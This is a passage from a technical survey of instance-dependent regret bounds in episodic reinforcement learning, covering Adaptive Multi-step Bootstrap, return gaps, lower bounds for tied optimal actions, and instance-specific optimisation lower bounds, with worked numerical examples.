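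The argument needs several visits to every w state. Before then, the proof relies on the bonus for a2's uncertain transitions, which is at least of order 1/N. This bonus is large enough only if Δ_min is smaller than about 1/(S log(S/δ)), which is at most about 0.002 for 100 states, even before accounting for constants. The theorem therefore doesn't cover example C, where the gap is 0.05, and the example's numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

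The theorem depends on a separate bonus at every later state, so other kinds of algorithm might still avoid the term. Simchowitz and Jamieson asked whether new algorithmic ideas could do this.

### Adaptive Multi-step Bootstrap

Xu and colleagues answered with an algorithm called Adaptive Multi-step Bootstrap (AMB), which uses observed rewards in states where it has found the right action and bootstraps in the others. Plain Monte Carlo estimation, which uses observed rewards everywhere, works only where the learner already plays the right actions. If the learner in example C still takes b2 in a quarter of its visits to the w states, the average reward after a2 is 0.375 instead of 0.5, however many episodes it averages.

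AMB assumes a layered MDP, so the state determines the step. For each state and action, it keeps an upper bound U(s, a) and a lower bound L(s, a) on Q*(s, a). If U(s, a) falls below the lower bound of another action in the same state, a can't be optimal, and AMB eliminates it. Once a state has only one action left, the state is decided, and AMB always takes that action and stops updating the state's bounds.

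After each episode, AMB goes back through the undecided states that it visited. For the state at step h, it finds the next undecided state in the episode, at step h′, and computes two targets:

```
upper target = rewards from step h to h′ − 1  +  U(s_h′)  +  bonus
lower target = rewards from step h to h′ − 1  +  L(s_h′)  −  bonus
```

where U(s) and L(s) are the highest upper and lower bounds among the remaining actions in s. If no undecided state follows, the targets contain only the observed rewards and the bonus. The new bound is a weighted average of the old bound and the target, with weight (H + 1)/(H + n) on the target at the nth visit. This is the learning rate of Jin and colleagues' Q-learning, and it makes old targets fade quickly. For H = 2, the first tenth of all targets together have a weight of only about one in a thousand.

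In example C, the w states have gaps of 1/2, so AMB narrows each to one action after a few visits, up to logarithmic factors. After that, each episode through a2 gives a target made up of one observed reward plus the bonus for a2. The interval for a2 then narrows like 1/√N, regardless of the number of w states. The early targets, which included the bonuses of the w states, soon have almost no weight.

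AMB also differs from an optimistic algorithm in undecided states, where it takes the remaining action with the widest interval, W(s, a) = U(s, a) − L(s, a), rather than the one with the highest upper bound. Elimination needs narrow intervals for all the remaining actions, but an optimistic rule rarely tries an action whose upper bound is not the highest, so that action's interval stays wide. Choosing among the remaining actions at random doesn't work either, because it can lead to exponentially large regret.

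It may seem risky to choose an action because the learner knows little about it, without regard to how good it looks. But the interval width also limits the loss. Suppose AMB takes action a in state s, and let a′ be the remaining action with the highest upper bound. Then

```
Δ(s, a) ≤ U(s, a′) − L(s, a)
        = W(s, a′) + W(s, a) + [ L(s, a′) − U(s, a) ]
        ≤ 2 · W(s, a)
```

The bracket is not positive, because otherwise AMB would have eliminated a. Also, W(s, a′) is at most W(s, a), because a has the widest interval. So whenever AMB takes a wrong action, that action's interval is at least half as wide as its gap.

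This also solves the problem of the optimal actions. Suppose AMB takes the only optimal action in an undecided state. At least one wrong action remains there, so by the same calculation the widest interval is at least half as wide as that wrong action's gap. The proof can therefore clip the optimal action's bonus at a threshold set by the smallest gap in its own state instead of the smallest gap in the whole problem. For a w state in example C, that gap is 0.5 instead of 0.05. Each optimal action adds no more to the bound than the closest wrong action in the same state, which is already in the sum.

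If a state has two optimal actions, AMB almost never eliminates either of them, so the state stays undecided. The proof then has only Δ_min to use as a threshold, as for StrongEuler. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

```
H²SA + [ Σ_{(s,a): Δ(s,a) > 0} H⁵/Δ(s, a)  +  |Z_mul| · H⁵/Δ_min ] · log(SAK/δ)
```

where S counts a state once for every step at which it can occur. The original proof of this bound contained errors, but a slightly different version of the algorithm does achieve the same leading terms.

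AMB's bound replaces Z_opt with Z_mul, the set of optimal choices at states with ties, so the extra term disappears if every state has a unique optimal action. The first term is also smaller than StrongEuler's burn-in term, which grows like S². But the bound contains H⁵ instead of H³, which is 400 times larger with 20 steps per episode. The learning rate requires a bonus of order √(H³/n), clipping at Δ/H turns this into H⁴/Δ, and summing the intervals along an episode adds one more factor of H. AMB's bound is therefore smaller only if the problem has many states and its smallest gap is far below the others.

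### Why ties still cost regret

Xu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can remove the Z_mul term in general. Their example contains a very large bandit but has only a few small gaps.

The states form a complete binary tree with n leaves. Each episode starts at the root. At every branching the agent chooses left or right, and the move is deterministic. At a leaf it takes one of A actions and receives a reward of 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, except that action a₁ at leaf x₁ gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + γ. The agent can reach every leaf and try every action there, so the tree is a bandit with nA arms, one of which is better than the others by γ.

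The table of gaps looks very different from this bandit. On the path from the root to x₁ there are log₂ n branchings, and a wrong turn at any of them loses γ. At x₁ itself, the A − 1 other actions also lose γ. Everywhere else, all choices are equally good, since the agent has already missed the better arm, and their gaps are zero. So

```
Σ 1/Δ   = (log₂ n + A − 1) / γ
|Z_mul| = (n − 1) · A + 2 · (n − 1 − log₂ n)
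```

Xu and colleagues give the sum of inverse gaps as proportional to (log S)/Δ_min. This leaves out the other actions at x₁, but their conclusion holds either way. With 1,024 leaves, 10 actions and γ = 0.05, only 19 choices in the tree have a positive gap, and their inverse gaps sum to 380, while 12,256 choices are tied.

The lower bound follows from a change of measure, as in the Lai–Robbins theorem for bandits. Take any action at a leaf other than x₁ and raise its probability of reward from 1/2 to 1/2 + 2γ. It is now the best arm in the tree, and a learner can find this out only by trying it. A consistent algorithm therefore has to try the action often enough in the original tree to notice such a change. The divergence between the two reward distributions is at most 32γ²/3, so as K grows it needs at least about 3 ln K/(32γ²) tries. Each of them loses γ, and there are (n − 1)A such actions,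 which gives

```
E[Regret(K)] ≥ about (3/32) · (n − 1) · A · ln K / γ
```

In the example, this is about 19,200 ln K, or 50 times the sum of the inverse gaps times ln K. Episode length can't account for the factor of 50, because an episode in this tree has only 11 steps. When the number of leaves doubles, the lower bound doubles, but the sum of the inverse gaps rises by only 1/γ.

The exact formula for regret, which multiplies each gap by the number of times the learner takes that action, still holds. Reaching any of the other 1,023 leaves takes exactly one wrong turn, which accounts for the whole loss. The learner can make this turn at only ten branchings, so it has to make each mistake far more than ln K/γ² times. A wrong turn at the root leads to 512 leaves, and the learner must test all ten actions at each of them.

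Xu and colleagues state the theorem for every size of Z_mul between S and SA/2, and they get the smaller sizes by reducing the number of actions at the leaves. The theorem shows that some problems of each size need this much regret, but others with as many ties may need much less. Suppose that in example C, b2 also had a mean reward of 1/2 in every w state. Z_mul would then have 200 elements, but the agent can't choose which w state it reaches. A single better action in one w state would therefore improve a2 by only a hundredth of that action's advantage. To make a2 better than a1, the action would need an advantage of more than 100 · 0.05 = 5, and rewards don't exceed 1. So the argument that a learner must test every tied action in the tree doesn't apply here.

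The theorem also limits how much AMB can gain over optimistic algorithms. Since |Z_opt| is at most |Z_mul| + HS, it is at most twice |Z_mul| once Z_mul has HS elements or more, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Replacing |Z_opt| with |Z_mul| then changes the term by at most a factor of two. The improvement is substantial only if most states have a unique optimal action.

### Reinforcement learning and contextual bandits

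In a contextual bandit, where actions do not affect the next state, the standard UCB rule has regret of order Σ 1/Δ(s, a) · log K, with no additional term for Δ_min or ties. Xu and colleagues conclude from their lower bound that no algorithm can achieve this regret bound for all MDPs, so reinforcement learning is strictly harder than contextual bandits by this measure.

The extra term arises because an action in an MDP competes with actions in other states, while its gap compares it only with actions in its own state. Suppose that the 1,024 leaves are the states of a contextual bandit, and that one of them appears at random in each round. At a leaf where all ten actions give a reward of 1/2, the learner can't lose anything. It also has no reason to compare these actions with those at x₁, because it can't move there, so it only has to tell actions apart within each state. In the tree, the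 agent chooses the leaf, so every action at every leaf is an alternative to every other. An action can therefore have zero gap, because it is one of ten equally good actions at its leaf, and still be a poor choice overall.

When every state has a unique optimal action, the separation disappears, up to powers of H. If the guarantee for AMB is correct, the S/Δ_min term in this case is a weakness of optimistic algorithms rather than something inherent to the problem.

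### Two faults in AMB and their repair

The published proof of that guarantee has two errors, which Zhang and colleagues reported in their paper on fine-grained regret bounds for Q-learning (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026). Both errors concern the claim that U(s, a) and L(s, a) are upper and lower bounds on Q*(s, a). The elimination of actions and the rest of the proof depend on this claim.

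No value can exceed H, so AMB truncates U(s, a) to H after every update, and it raises L(s, a) to 0 if it would be negative. The proof treats U(s, a) as a weighted average of all past targets, which is false once truncation occurs. For example, if H = 2 and the targets are 3.0 and then 1.6, the second target has weight 3/4, and the weighted average is 0.25 · 3.0 + 0.75 · 1.6 = 1.95. AMB stores the first target as 2.0, so it ends up with 0.25 · 2.0 + 0.75 · 1.6 = 1.70. If Q* is 1.9, the stored value is not an upper bound on Q*, even though the weighted average is.

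In general, truncation can only make U(s, a) smaller than the weighted average. To prove that U(s, a) is an upper bound, we have to show that it is large enough, so this inequality goes in the wrong direction. This is a hole in the proof, but it doesn't show that AMB's bounds fail in practice.

The proof bounds the sum of the random errors in the targets with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which applies to errors that average to zero given everything that happened before. Xu and colleagues split the target into the observed rewards and the value of the next undecided state, and compared each part with an expected value. But these expected values ignore that the point where one part ends and the other begins is random and depends on which states AMB has decided so far.

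In Example C, the mean observed reward and the mean value of the next undecided state both change as AMB decides more of the w states. Suppose AMB has decided half of them. If a2 leads to a decided state, the observed reward has mean 1/2 and nothing follows. If a2 leads to an undecided state, there is no observed reward yet, and the value of that state is 1/2. Both parts therefore have mean 1/4. When AMB has decided all the w states, the means are 1/2 and 0. A fixed expected value for either part would be wrong in most episodes, and the errors would not average to zero.

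The two means add up to 1/2 in both cases, which is Q* for a2. Zhang and colleagues prove that this always holds, working backwards from the last step. After taking a in s, the agent reaches a next state s′. If s′ is undecided, the target contains the value of s′, which is V*(s′) apart from the error in the learner's bounds. If s′ is decided, the learner takes the optimal action there, and by induction the means of the two parts from s′ onward add up to V*(s′). In either case, Bellman's equation gives Q*(s, a). The only action left in a decided state is optimal if the bounds were valid in all earlier episodes, so the proof also proceeds episode by episode.

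The corrected algorithm, Refined AMB, differs little from the original. It truncates U(s) and L(s), the bounds for whole states, instead of the bounds for single actions. The weighted average is then exact, and the values used in later targets still lie between 0 and H. The proof compares each part of the target with its mean given the past, including the current set of decided states. It also treats the two parts as a single error, so it applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality only once, which halves the bonus.

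With these changes, the remaining steps of Xu and colleagues' proof go through. The expected regret of Refined AMB is at most a constant times

```
[ Σ_{(s,a,h): Δ_h(s,a) > 0} H⁵/Δ_h(s, a)  +  |Z_mul| · H⁵/Δ_min ] · log(SAT)
```

This version has no separate burn-in term, because the two terms shown are at least as large, up to a constant. No gap exceeds H, so each triple in Z_sub or Z_mul adds at least H⁴ times the logarithm. At most HS of the HSA triples belong to unique optimal actions, so with two or more actions per state, at least half of all triples are in Z_sub or Z_mul.

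Zhang and colleagues also analyse a simpler algorithm, ULCB-Hoeffding, which still eliminates actions and takes the one with the widest interval but always bootstraps from the next state. Their bound for it contains |Z_opt|/Δ_min, as does their bound for optimistic Q-learning. In example C, ULCB-Hoeffding would still average the bonuses of all the w states and would need about 40,000 tries of a2. The use of observed rewards in decided states is therefore what removes the S/Δ_min term, and elimination helps only by identifying those states.

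## Do small gaps matter in states that good play never reaches?

The bounds of Simchowitz and Jamieson and of Xu and colleagues add at least 1/Δ for every wrong action, wherever it occurs. In example A, the inverse gaps sum to about 105, and 100 of that comes from b2 in state w, which an optimal agent never visits. Dann and colleagues use their driving example to argue that such terms are unnecessary, because a learner need not find the best action in a state that it can reach only through a large mistake.

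The bandit argument shows why. Suppose that the learner in example A knows the transitions and gives each action at step 2 the bonus √(2 ln K / n). It goes to w only if some action there has an index at least as high as the best index in u, which is at least 0.9 because the learner is optimistic. So whenever it tries b1 in w, the index of b1 is at least 0.9, although its mean reward is 0.60. The bonus must then be at least half the difference of 0.30, and the same holds for b2 with a difference of 0.31:

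```
tries of b1 in w ≤ 8 ln K / 0.30²   ≈ 1,228 for K = 10⁶
tries of b2 in w ≤ 8 ln K / 0.31²   ≈ 1,150
```

These tries add at most about 725 to the regret in total, and this bound doesn't depend on the gap of 0.01 between b1 and b2. By the same argument, separating b1 from b2 could take up to 8 ln K / 0.01² ≈ 1.1 million tries, which is more than the number of episodes. The learner stops going to w long before that, and from then on, not knowing which action is better there adds no regret.

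### The example with c and ε

Dann and colleagues make the point with a similar problem. All transitions are deterministic, and the only reward comes at the end of an episode. In state s1, action a1 leads to a reward of c + ε, and a2 leads to state s2. In s2, a3 gives a reward of ε and a4 gives nothing. Here ε is much smaller than c. The gap of a2 is c, and the gap of a4 is ε.

Earlier bounds for optimistic algorithms give a regret of order

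```
H log K · ( 1/c + 1/ε + S/ε )
```

where the last term comes from the optimal choices. Yet a good learner only has to find out that a2 is worse than a1, which takes about log K / c² episodes and costs about log K / c. The new bound is of order SH log K / c. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1/√K, it grows like log K, while the earlier bounds are no better than the worst-case rate of √K.

A small gap on the optimal path does matter. Dann and colleagues extend the example with a second choice after a1, where one action gives ε/2 less reward than the other. Every consistent algorithm must then have regret on the order of log K / ε, because the slightly worse policy is hard to distinguish from the best one. Earlier bounds include a 1/ε term for nearly every optimal choice in the problem, which adds up to about SA log K / ε. In the new bound, only choices along the slightly worse policy contribute terms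 that large.

### The return gap

To get such a bound, Dann and colleagues replace the gap at each state and action by the return gap. They assume a layered MDP, so the state determines the step. Let M(s, a) be the event that the agent reaches s and takes a, and has made at least one mistake by then, where a itself may be the mistake. If some policy can produce this event, the return gap is

```
return gap(s, a) = max{ Δ(s, a),  min over π of (1/H) · E_π[ Δ(s_1, a_1) + … + Δ(s, a) | M(s, a) ] }
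```

where the minimum covers the policies that can produce M(s, a). Otherwise the return gap is zero.

The sum adds the gaps of the actions the agent takes up to and including a. By the exact formula for regret, this is the loss the agent has incurred by the time it leaves s. If that loss is large under every policy, the learner soon stops visiting the pair (s, a), however similar the actions in s are. The minimum is needed because the learner might reach s through the mistake with the smallest loss, which is the hardest to rule out.

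The event M(s, a) requires a mistake because a visit without one gives no information about how much return mistakes lose. Suppose again that a1 in example A leads to w with probability 0.01. Optimal play then sometimes reaches w and takes b1 there without losing any return. If such visits counted, the return gap of b1 in w would be zero, and dividing by it would make the bound useless.

Conditioning on the visit also makes the probability of the visit irrelevant. In the same variation, a policy that takes a1 and then b2 in w has a policy gap of only 0.0001. Its loss given that it reaches w and takes b2 is still 0.01, so b2 in w again has a return gap of 0.01.

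The factor 1/H turns the sum of the gaps into an average over the episode. It appears because, in the proof, the overestimate that leads to a mistake may consist of small surpluses at all H steps. It makes earlier losses count for less in long episodes. With H = 20, an earlier loss of 0.3 raises the return gap at a later state only to 0.015. The action's own gap enters the maximum without this factor.

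With deterministic transitions, the definition becomes simpler. Let v* be the best possible return of an episode, and let v*(s, a) be the best return among policies that visit (s, a) and have made a mistake by then. The best such policy makes no further mistakes, so

```
return gap(s, a) = max{ Δ(s, a),  (v* − v*(s, a)) / H }
```

### Return gaps in example A

The original example A has deterministic transitions, H = 2 and v* = 0.9. For b2 in w, the only policy to consider takes a2 and then b2, which returns 0.59. Its average loss per step is (0.9 − 0.59)/2 = 0.155, well above the gap of 0.01 for b2 itself. An agent can take a1 at the start, or b1 in u, only if it has made no mistake so far, so these choices have a return gap of zero.

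The table compares what each choice adds to the two kinds of bound. The fifth column uses 1/Δ for suboptimal actions and 1/Δ_min for optimal ones, as in the bound of Simchowitz and Jamieson.

| State and action | Gap | Average loss so far | Return gap | Inverse, ordinary gaps | Inverse, return gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, a1 | 0 | – | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| start, a2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
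| u, b1 | 0 | – | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| u, b2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| w, b1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 100 | 6.7 |
| w, b2 | 0.01 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Sum | | | | about 405 | about 18.5 |

The ordinary gaps give about 105 for the wrong actions and 300 for the three optimal choices. The return gaps give 18.5 in total, before horizon and variance factors. That total includes a term for b1 in w, although b1 is optimal there, because an agent that takes it has already taken a wrong action.

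Return gaps also remove the jump at some ties. As the reward for b2 in w rises from 0.59 to 0.60, the sum with return gaps rises smoothly from 18.5 to 18.7. The jump remains if the near-tie is in u, because u is on the optimal path and a learner has to decide between the actions there.

### The improved bound for StrongEuler

Dann and colleagues didn't change the algorithm. They proved a better bound for StrongEuler, and their proof also works for other model-based optimistic algorithms such as UCBVI. Leaving out constants and burn-in terms, the old and new bounds are

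```
old:  Σ_{Δ > 0} H · Var(s, a)/Δ(s, a) · log K  +  Σ_{Δ = 0} H · Var_max/Δ_min · log K
new:  Σ_{return gap > 0} Var(s, a)/(return gap of (s, a)) · log K
```

where Var(s, a) is the variance from StrongEuler's surplus bound and Var_max is its largest value. The new bound has one factor of H less. In example A this doubles the advantage, to about 811 against 18.5.

The new bound is never worse than the old one. A return gap is at least as large as the ordinary gap, so the terms for wrong actions are no larger. If an optimal action has a positive return gap, the agent has already made at least one mistake, which lost at least Δ_min. Averaged over the H steps, the loss is at least Δ_min/H, so its inverse is at most the H/Δ_min of the old bound.

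The improvement comes from a different clipping threshold. In Dann and colleagues' version of the clipping proof, subtracting Δ_min/(2H) from each surplus after the first mistake is harmless because it removes at most half of the loss in total. Any other amounts θ(s, a) with this property would do as well, so the proof can use

```
V*_1(s_1) − V^π_1(s_1) ≤ 4 · E_π [ Σ_h clip[ surplus(s_h, a_h) | max(Δ(s_h, a_h)/4, θ(s_h, a_h)) ] ]

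provided that  E_π[ sum of θ from the first mistake onward ] ≤ half of the loss of π
```

They choose θ in proportion to the loss of the policy that the learner is playing:

```
θ(s, a) = (1/(2H)) · E_π[ Δ(s_1, a_1) + … + Δ(s_H, a_H) | M(s, a) ]
```

If π can't reach (s, a) after a mistake, θ(s, a) is infinite and the surplus there drops out of the proof. The condition holds because, at each step h, the sum over all pairs of θ(s, a) times the probability of M(s, a) is 1/(2H) times the loss in episodes with a mistake by step h. That is at most 1/(2H) times the whole loss, so the total over all H steps is at most half of the loss.

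For b1 in w, the old threshold is 0.01/4 = 0.0025. When the learner plays a2 and then b1, the new one is 0.3/4 = 0.075. Since a surplus shrinks like 1/√n after n visits, it falls below the new threshold after 1/900 as many visits. In general, the new threshold is at least a quarter of the return gap, and adding up the surpluses above it gives the new bound.

An experiment by Dann and colleagues agrees with the theory on the main point. They ran UCBVI for 500,000 episodes on a three-step problem with deterministic transitions, and repeated each run five times. One gap was fixed at 0.5, while the smallest gap in the problem ranged from about 0.0014 to 0.36. In the small version of the problem, regret did not obviously depend on the smallest gap. In a version with 251 actions at the start, regret was lower than the bound suggests. Dann and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound doesn't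 accurately capture how regret depends on S and A, at least for deterministic transitions.

### Lower bounds

Dann and colleagues proved two lower bounds for consistent algorithms because an upper bound alone doesn't show which gaps unavoidably contribute to regret. Both bounds assume normally distributed rewards with variance 1/2 and optimal values of at most 1.

In the first, every state is one that some optimal policy visits with positive probability. Then

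```
liminf_{K→∞}  E[Regret(K)] / ln K  ≥  Σ_{Δ(s,a) > 0}  1/Δ(s, a)
```

To prove it, they raise the reward of one wrong action by its gap, which makes the action as good as the best one in its state. Optimal play reaches this state, so the modified problem has a new optimal policy. The learner must try the action about ln K / Δ² times to rule out the modified problem, and each try adds Δ to the regret. If optimal play never reached the state, the modification would not change the best return. In example A, raising the reward of b2 in w by 0.01 still leaves a1 better by 0.3.

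Ordinary gaps therefore measure the difficulty of a problem when optimal play covers all its states. In the variation of example A where a1 leads to w with probability 0.01, the lower bound is 105 · ln K. The inverse return gaps sum to about 112, because b2 in w counts fully again while the contribution of optimal choices has shrunk from 300 to about 7. The lower bound would stay nearly the same if a1 led to w only once in a billion episodes, because it describes the limit of large K. A learner with a million episodes would almost certainly never reach w after taking a1. Simchowitz and Jamieson had earlier proved a lower bound larger by a factor of H, but only for a particular set of problems.

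The second lower bound covers deterministic transitions and allows states that optimal play never reaches. What counts here is the difference in return between the best policy and the best policy that visits (s, a):

```
liminf_{K→∞}  E[Regret(K)] / ln K  ≥  Σ  1 / ( H · (v* − best return through (s, a)) )
```

The sum runs over the reachable pairs that no optimal policy visits. The proof raises the reward at (s, a) by this difference, so that a policy through (s, a) becomes optimal. The factor 1/H is there because one episode can test up to H pairs. For example A, the lower bound is about 5.9 · ln K. The gap of 0.01 affects this bound only through the difference between 0.30 and 0.31.

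With deterministic transitions, the new upper bound for StrongEuler is larger than this lower bound by up to a factor of H², and it also includes state-action pairs on an optimal path that the agent can also reach after a mistake. When the optimal policy is unique, Dann and colleagues can remove these pairs, so the leading terms of the two bounds differ only by the factor of H². When several policies are optimal, the lower bound may have only a few terms while the upper bound has on the order of SA.

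### Why optimistic algorithms fall short when optimal policies tie

A better analysis can't remove this difference, because optimistic algorithms have higher regret on some problems with ties. In an example by Dann and colleagues, each episode has two halves. In each half, the agent can take a single path that gives ε extra reward or one of n other paths that don't. The transitions let it collect the extra reward only once, so an optimal policy takes the single path in exactly one half. An agent that takes one of the n paths in both halves loses ε.

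A learner can explore all of these paths without regret by always taking the single path in the other half. Only the link that joins the n paths of the first half to those of the second lies on no optimal path. Testing that link adds about log K / ε to the regret, regardless of n.

An optimistic learner instead spreads its visits over the n paths, so each of them keeps a larger bonus than the single path, and the learner chooses one of the n paths in both halves. It continues until it has visited every path about log(1/δ)/ε² times, where δ is the algorithm's probability of failure. Regret is then at least of order S log(1/δ)/ε, because the number of states grows with n. With δ = 1/K, the usual choice for a bound on expected regret, this is about S times the lower bound. Unlike Simchowitz and Jamieson's construction, this one needs no random transitions, but the proof requires n to be at least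 2,304 and ε to be sufficiently small.

### What return gaps leave unsolved

Return gaps don't remove the S/Δ_min term of optimistic algorithms. In example C, each of the 100 optimal choices in the w states has a return gap of 0.05/2 = 0.025 and adds 40 to the sum. The total is about 4,222, compared with about 4,524 for the old bound, including its factor of H. The improvement is small because the mistake that leads to these states is the smallest in the problem.

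AMB, by contrast, removes the S/Δ_min term in example C, but its bound still includes 100 for b2 in w in example A. Dann and colleagues expected their analysis to improve AMB's bound too, but the latest fine-grained bounds don't combine the two ideas. Zhang and colleagues proved one of these bounds in 2026 for UCB-Bernstein+, a form of Q-learning whose bonuses depend on estimated variances. Their bound uses ordinary gaps for wrong actions, so b2 in w still adds 100 in example A, ignoring other factors.

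Their bound is finer for optimal choices, because the smallest gap at each step affects only the terms for optimal choices at later steps. In example A, the gap of 0.01 occurs at the last step, so it affects none of these terms, and the terms for the optimal choices in u and w depend on the gap of 0.3 from step 1. Their paper assumes deterministic rewards. If transitions are deterministic too, the bound grows only like 1/Δ_min^(1/3), so a gap 1,000 times smaller makes the bound only ten times larger. The first lower bound of Dann and colleagues implies that no algorithm can achieve this in general when rewards are noisy.

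The lower bounds are also incomplete. Dann and colleagues have no formula in terms of gaps for problems with random transitions in which optimal play never reaches some states. Even with deterministic transitions, their formula assumes that optimal values are at most 1. Without this assumption, a reward may already be so close to its maximum that raising it alone can't make a policy optimal, so several rewards have to be raised together. Dann and colleagues give a problem where considering only the best policy through each state-action pair underestimates the necessary regret by a factor of order SA. Finding the right amount in such cases requires solving an optimisation problem over all the policies a learner could play.

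## What is the least regret that any algorithm can have on a given problem?

Some lower bounds on regret show only that at least one problem with certain gaps is hard, while others apply to each given problem. Xu and colleagues' theorem about ties is of the first kind, so another MDP with the same number of ties and the same Δ_min may need far less regret. The Lai–Robbins theorem gives a lower bound for each bandit on the regret of any consistent algorithm.

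### A hard problem for every set of gaps

Simchowitz and Jamieson proved that the sum over wrong actions in StrongEuler's bound is unavoidable in the sense that hard problems exist. Choose any gaps below H/8 for the actions in S states, with at least one gap of zero in each state. Then there is an MDP with S + 2 states that has these gaps at step 1, and on which every consistent algorithm satisfies

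```
liminf_{K→∞}  E[Regret(K)] / ln T  ≥  constant · Σ_{Δ(s,a) > 0}  H² / Δ(s, a)
```

In this MDP, each episode starts at random in one of the S states. The action at step 1 gives no reward and leads to either a good state, with reward 1 per step, or a bad state, with reward 1/2 per step. The agent stays in that state until the episode ends. The best action leads to the good state with probability 3/4, and an action with gap Δ leads there with probability 3/4 − 2Δ/(H − 1). Over the remaining H − 1 steps, the good state gives (H − 1)/2 more reward than the bad one, so the lower probability reduces the expected reward by exactly Δ.

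An episode of any length gives the learner only one useful observation about the action: which of the two states came next. To detect a difference of 2Δ/(H − 1) between two probabilities, the learner needs on the order of H²/Δ² tries, and each try adds Δ to the regret. With H = 21 and Δ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.70, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.0064. A consistent learner must therefore take the wrong action about 156 ln K times, for a regret of 78 ln K. In a bandit with normally distributed rewards of variance 1, a wrong arm with the same gap adds only 4 ln K to the regret.

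StrongEuler's upper bound has H³ where this lower bound has H², and Simchowitz and Jamieson left open which power is right. Chen, Zhou and colleagues later reduced the H³ to H², which settles the question for the terms that come from wrong actions.

A learner may also start with data from a similar problem. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) gives a lower bound of the same form, with a reduction for each state-action pair. If the similar problem has the same transitions and supplied N samples of a pair, the reduction is of order N · Δ(s, a), which is the regret the learner would have incurred by collecting those samples itself. The reduction shrinks as the two problems' transitions differ more, and it disappears when the difference is large compared with the gap.

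### The lower bound for one given problem

Tirinzoni and colleagues derived a lower bound for a given episodic MDP M. It is the solution of an optimisation problem, in which we look for the cheapest exploration that a good algorithm could get away with. Let η_h(s, a) be the expected number of times the learner takes a in s at step h, divided by ln K. Then regret divided by ln K is, in the limit, at least the value of

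```
minimise     Σ_{s,a,h}  η_h(s, a) · Δ_h(s, a)

subject to   Σ_{s,a,h}  η_h(s, a) · KL_h(s, a)  ≥  1 − α           for every alternative problem M′

             Σ_a η_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P_{h−1}(s | s′, a′) · η_{h−1}(s′, a′)    for all s and h > 1

             η_1(s, a) = 0                                         if no episode starts in s
```

The objective is the regret, written exactly as visits times gaps. The bound covers algorithms with regret at most c · K^α on every problem, where c may depend on the problem. A consistent algorithm satisfies this for every α above zero, so we can replace 1 − α by 1. For an algorithm with only a √K guarantee, α is 1/2 and the bound is half as large.

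In the information constraint, KL_h(s, a) is the divergence between the distributions of rewards and next states that M and M′ produce after a in s at step h, so the sum measures how much evidence the learner collects against M′. Each alternative M′ has two properties. First, no optimal policy of M is optimal in M′, so a learner that mistakes M′ for M keeps losing reward. Second, M′ has the same rewards and transitions as M wherever optimal play in M goes. A good learner plays optimally in M nearly all the time, so it would notice any difference there without extra regret. It has to incur regret only to collect evidence against problems that look identical under optimal play.

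The last two lines form the dynamics constraint, which requires the number of visits to a state to equal the number of times the learner arrives there from the previous step. Without this constraint, the learner could collect observations in any state, as if it had a simulator that could start anywhere.

The dynamics constraint holds exactly when some mixture of policies produces the visits. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem with one variable ω(π) per policy:

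```
minimise     Σ_π  ω(π) · Γ(π)
subject to   Σ_π  ω(π) · KL_π  ≥  1 − α     for every alternative problem M′
```

where Γ(π) is the policy gap and KL_π is the evidence against M′ that one episode of π gives on average. This form is easier to read but harder to compute. For 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, it has 2¹⁰⁰ variables instead of 200.

In Example A, suppose that rewards at step 2 are normally distributed with variance 1, and that the learner knows everything except their means. The divergence between two such rewards is half the squared difference of their means. Optimal play takes a1 and then b1, so an alternative problem can change only the means of the other three actions at step 2. To make a policy optimal, the alternative must raise the mean of the last reward on that policy's path by the policy gap Γ, and the learner needs 2 ln K / Γ² episodes of the policy to rule this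 out.

| Behaviour | Policy gap | Episodes needed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, then b2 | 0.50 | 8.0 ln K | 4.0 ln K |
| a2, then b1 | 0.30 | 22.2 ln K | 6.7 ln K |
| a2, then b2 | 0.31 | 20.8 ln K | 6.5 ln K |
| Sum | | | 17.1 ln K |

For comparison, summing the bandit formula 2/Δ over the three wrong actions gives about 211 ln K, almost all of it from the gap of 0.01 in w. Without the dynamics constraint, the least regret appears to be only 4.2 ln K. The learner could then try b1 in w with no regret, because its gap is zero, and b2 with a regret of 0.01 each time, without incurring the regret of 0.30 for getting to w.

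### The dynamics constraint in the binary tree

In example A, the dynamics constraint raises the bound by a factor of four. The factor is far larger in the binary tree that Xu and colleagues used for their theorem about ties. Tirinzoni and colleagues study a version of this tree with known transitions and normally distributed rewards of variance 1. All mean rewards are zero except for one action at the leftmost leaf, which has mean Δ_min.

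Take S = 1,023 states, which gives 10 levels and 512 leaves, and A = 10 actions at each leaf. Only 18 choices have a positive gap, the nine wrong turns on the way to the best leaf and the nine other actions there. Without the dynamics constraint, the learner can try every tied action elsewhere for free, so only these 18 choices cost anything:

```
without the dynamics constraint:  18 · 2(1 − α)/Δ_min          =  36(1 − α)/Δ_min
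with the dynamics constraint:     at least SA · (1 − α)/Δ_min  =  10,230(1 − α)/Δ_min
```

The larger number comes from the 5,119 inferior actions at the leaves. As in Xu and colleagues' proof, the learner has to test each of them 2(1 − α) ln K/Δ_min² times, and each test adds Δ_min to the regret. The coefficient of ln K is therefore 10,238(1 − α)/Δ_min, slightly more than the simpler formula gives. The dynamics constraint thus recovers their lower bound.

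Tirinzoni and colleagues also proved that, without the constraint, the value is at most a sum of terms, one for each wrong action. Each term depends only on how hard it is to tell that the action is worse than the best one in its state, and it is at most of order H²/Δ. The sum is the exact answer if optimal play reaches every state at every step with positive probability, even if some states have ties. The learner can then test a wrong action by following an optimal policy, deviating once in that action's state, and continuing optimally. Each test adds one gap of regret, and reaching the state adds none. So ties can greatly increase regret only if they occur where optimal play doesn't reach.

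### Why the optimal state distribution must be unique

The theorem assumes that all optimal policies of M reach each state at each step with the same probability. The proof needs this assumption because it uses the change-of-measure inequality of Garivier and colleagues, extended to sum over states, actions and steps. That inequality requires an event that is likely in M and very unlikely in the alternative M′.

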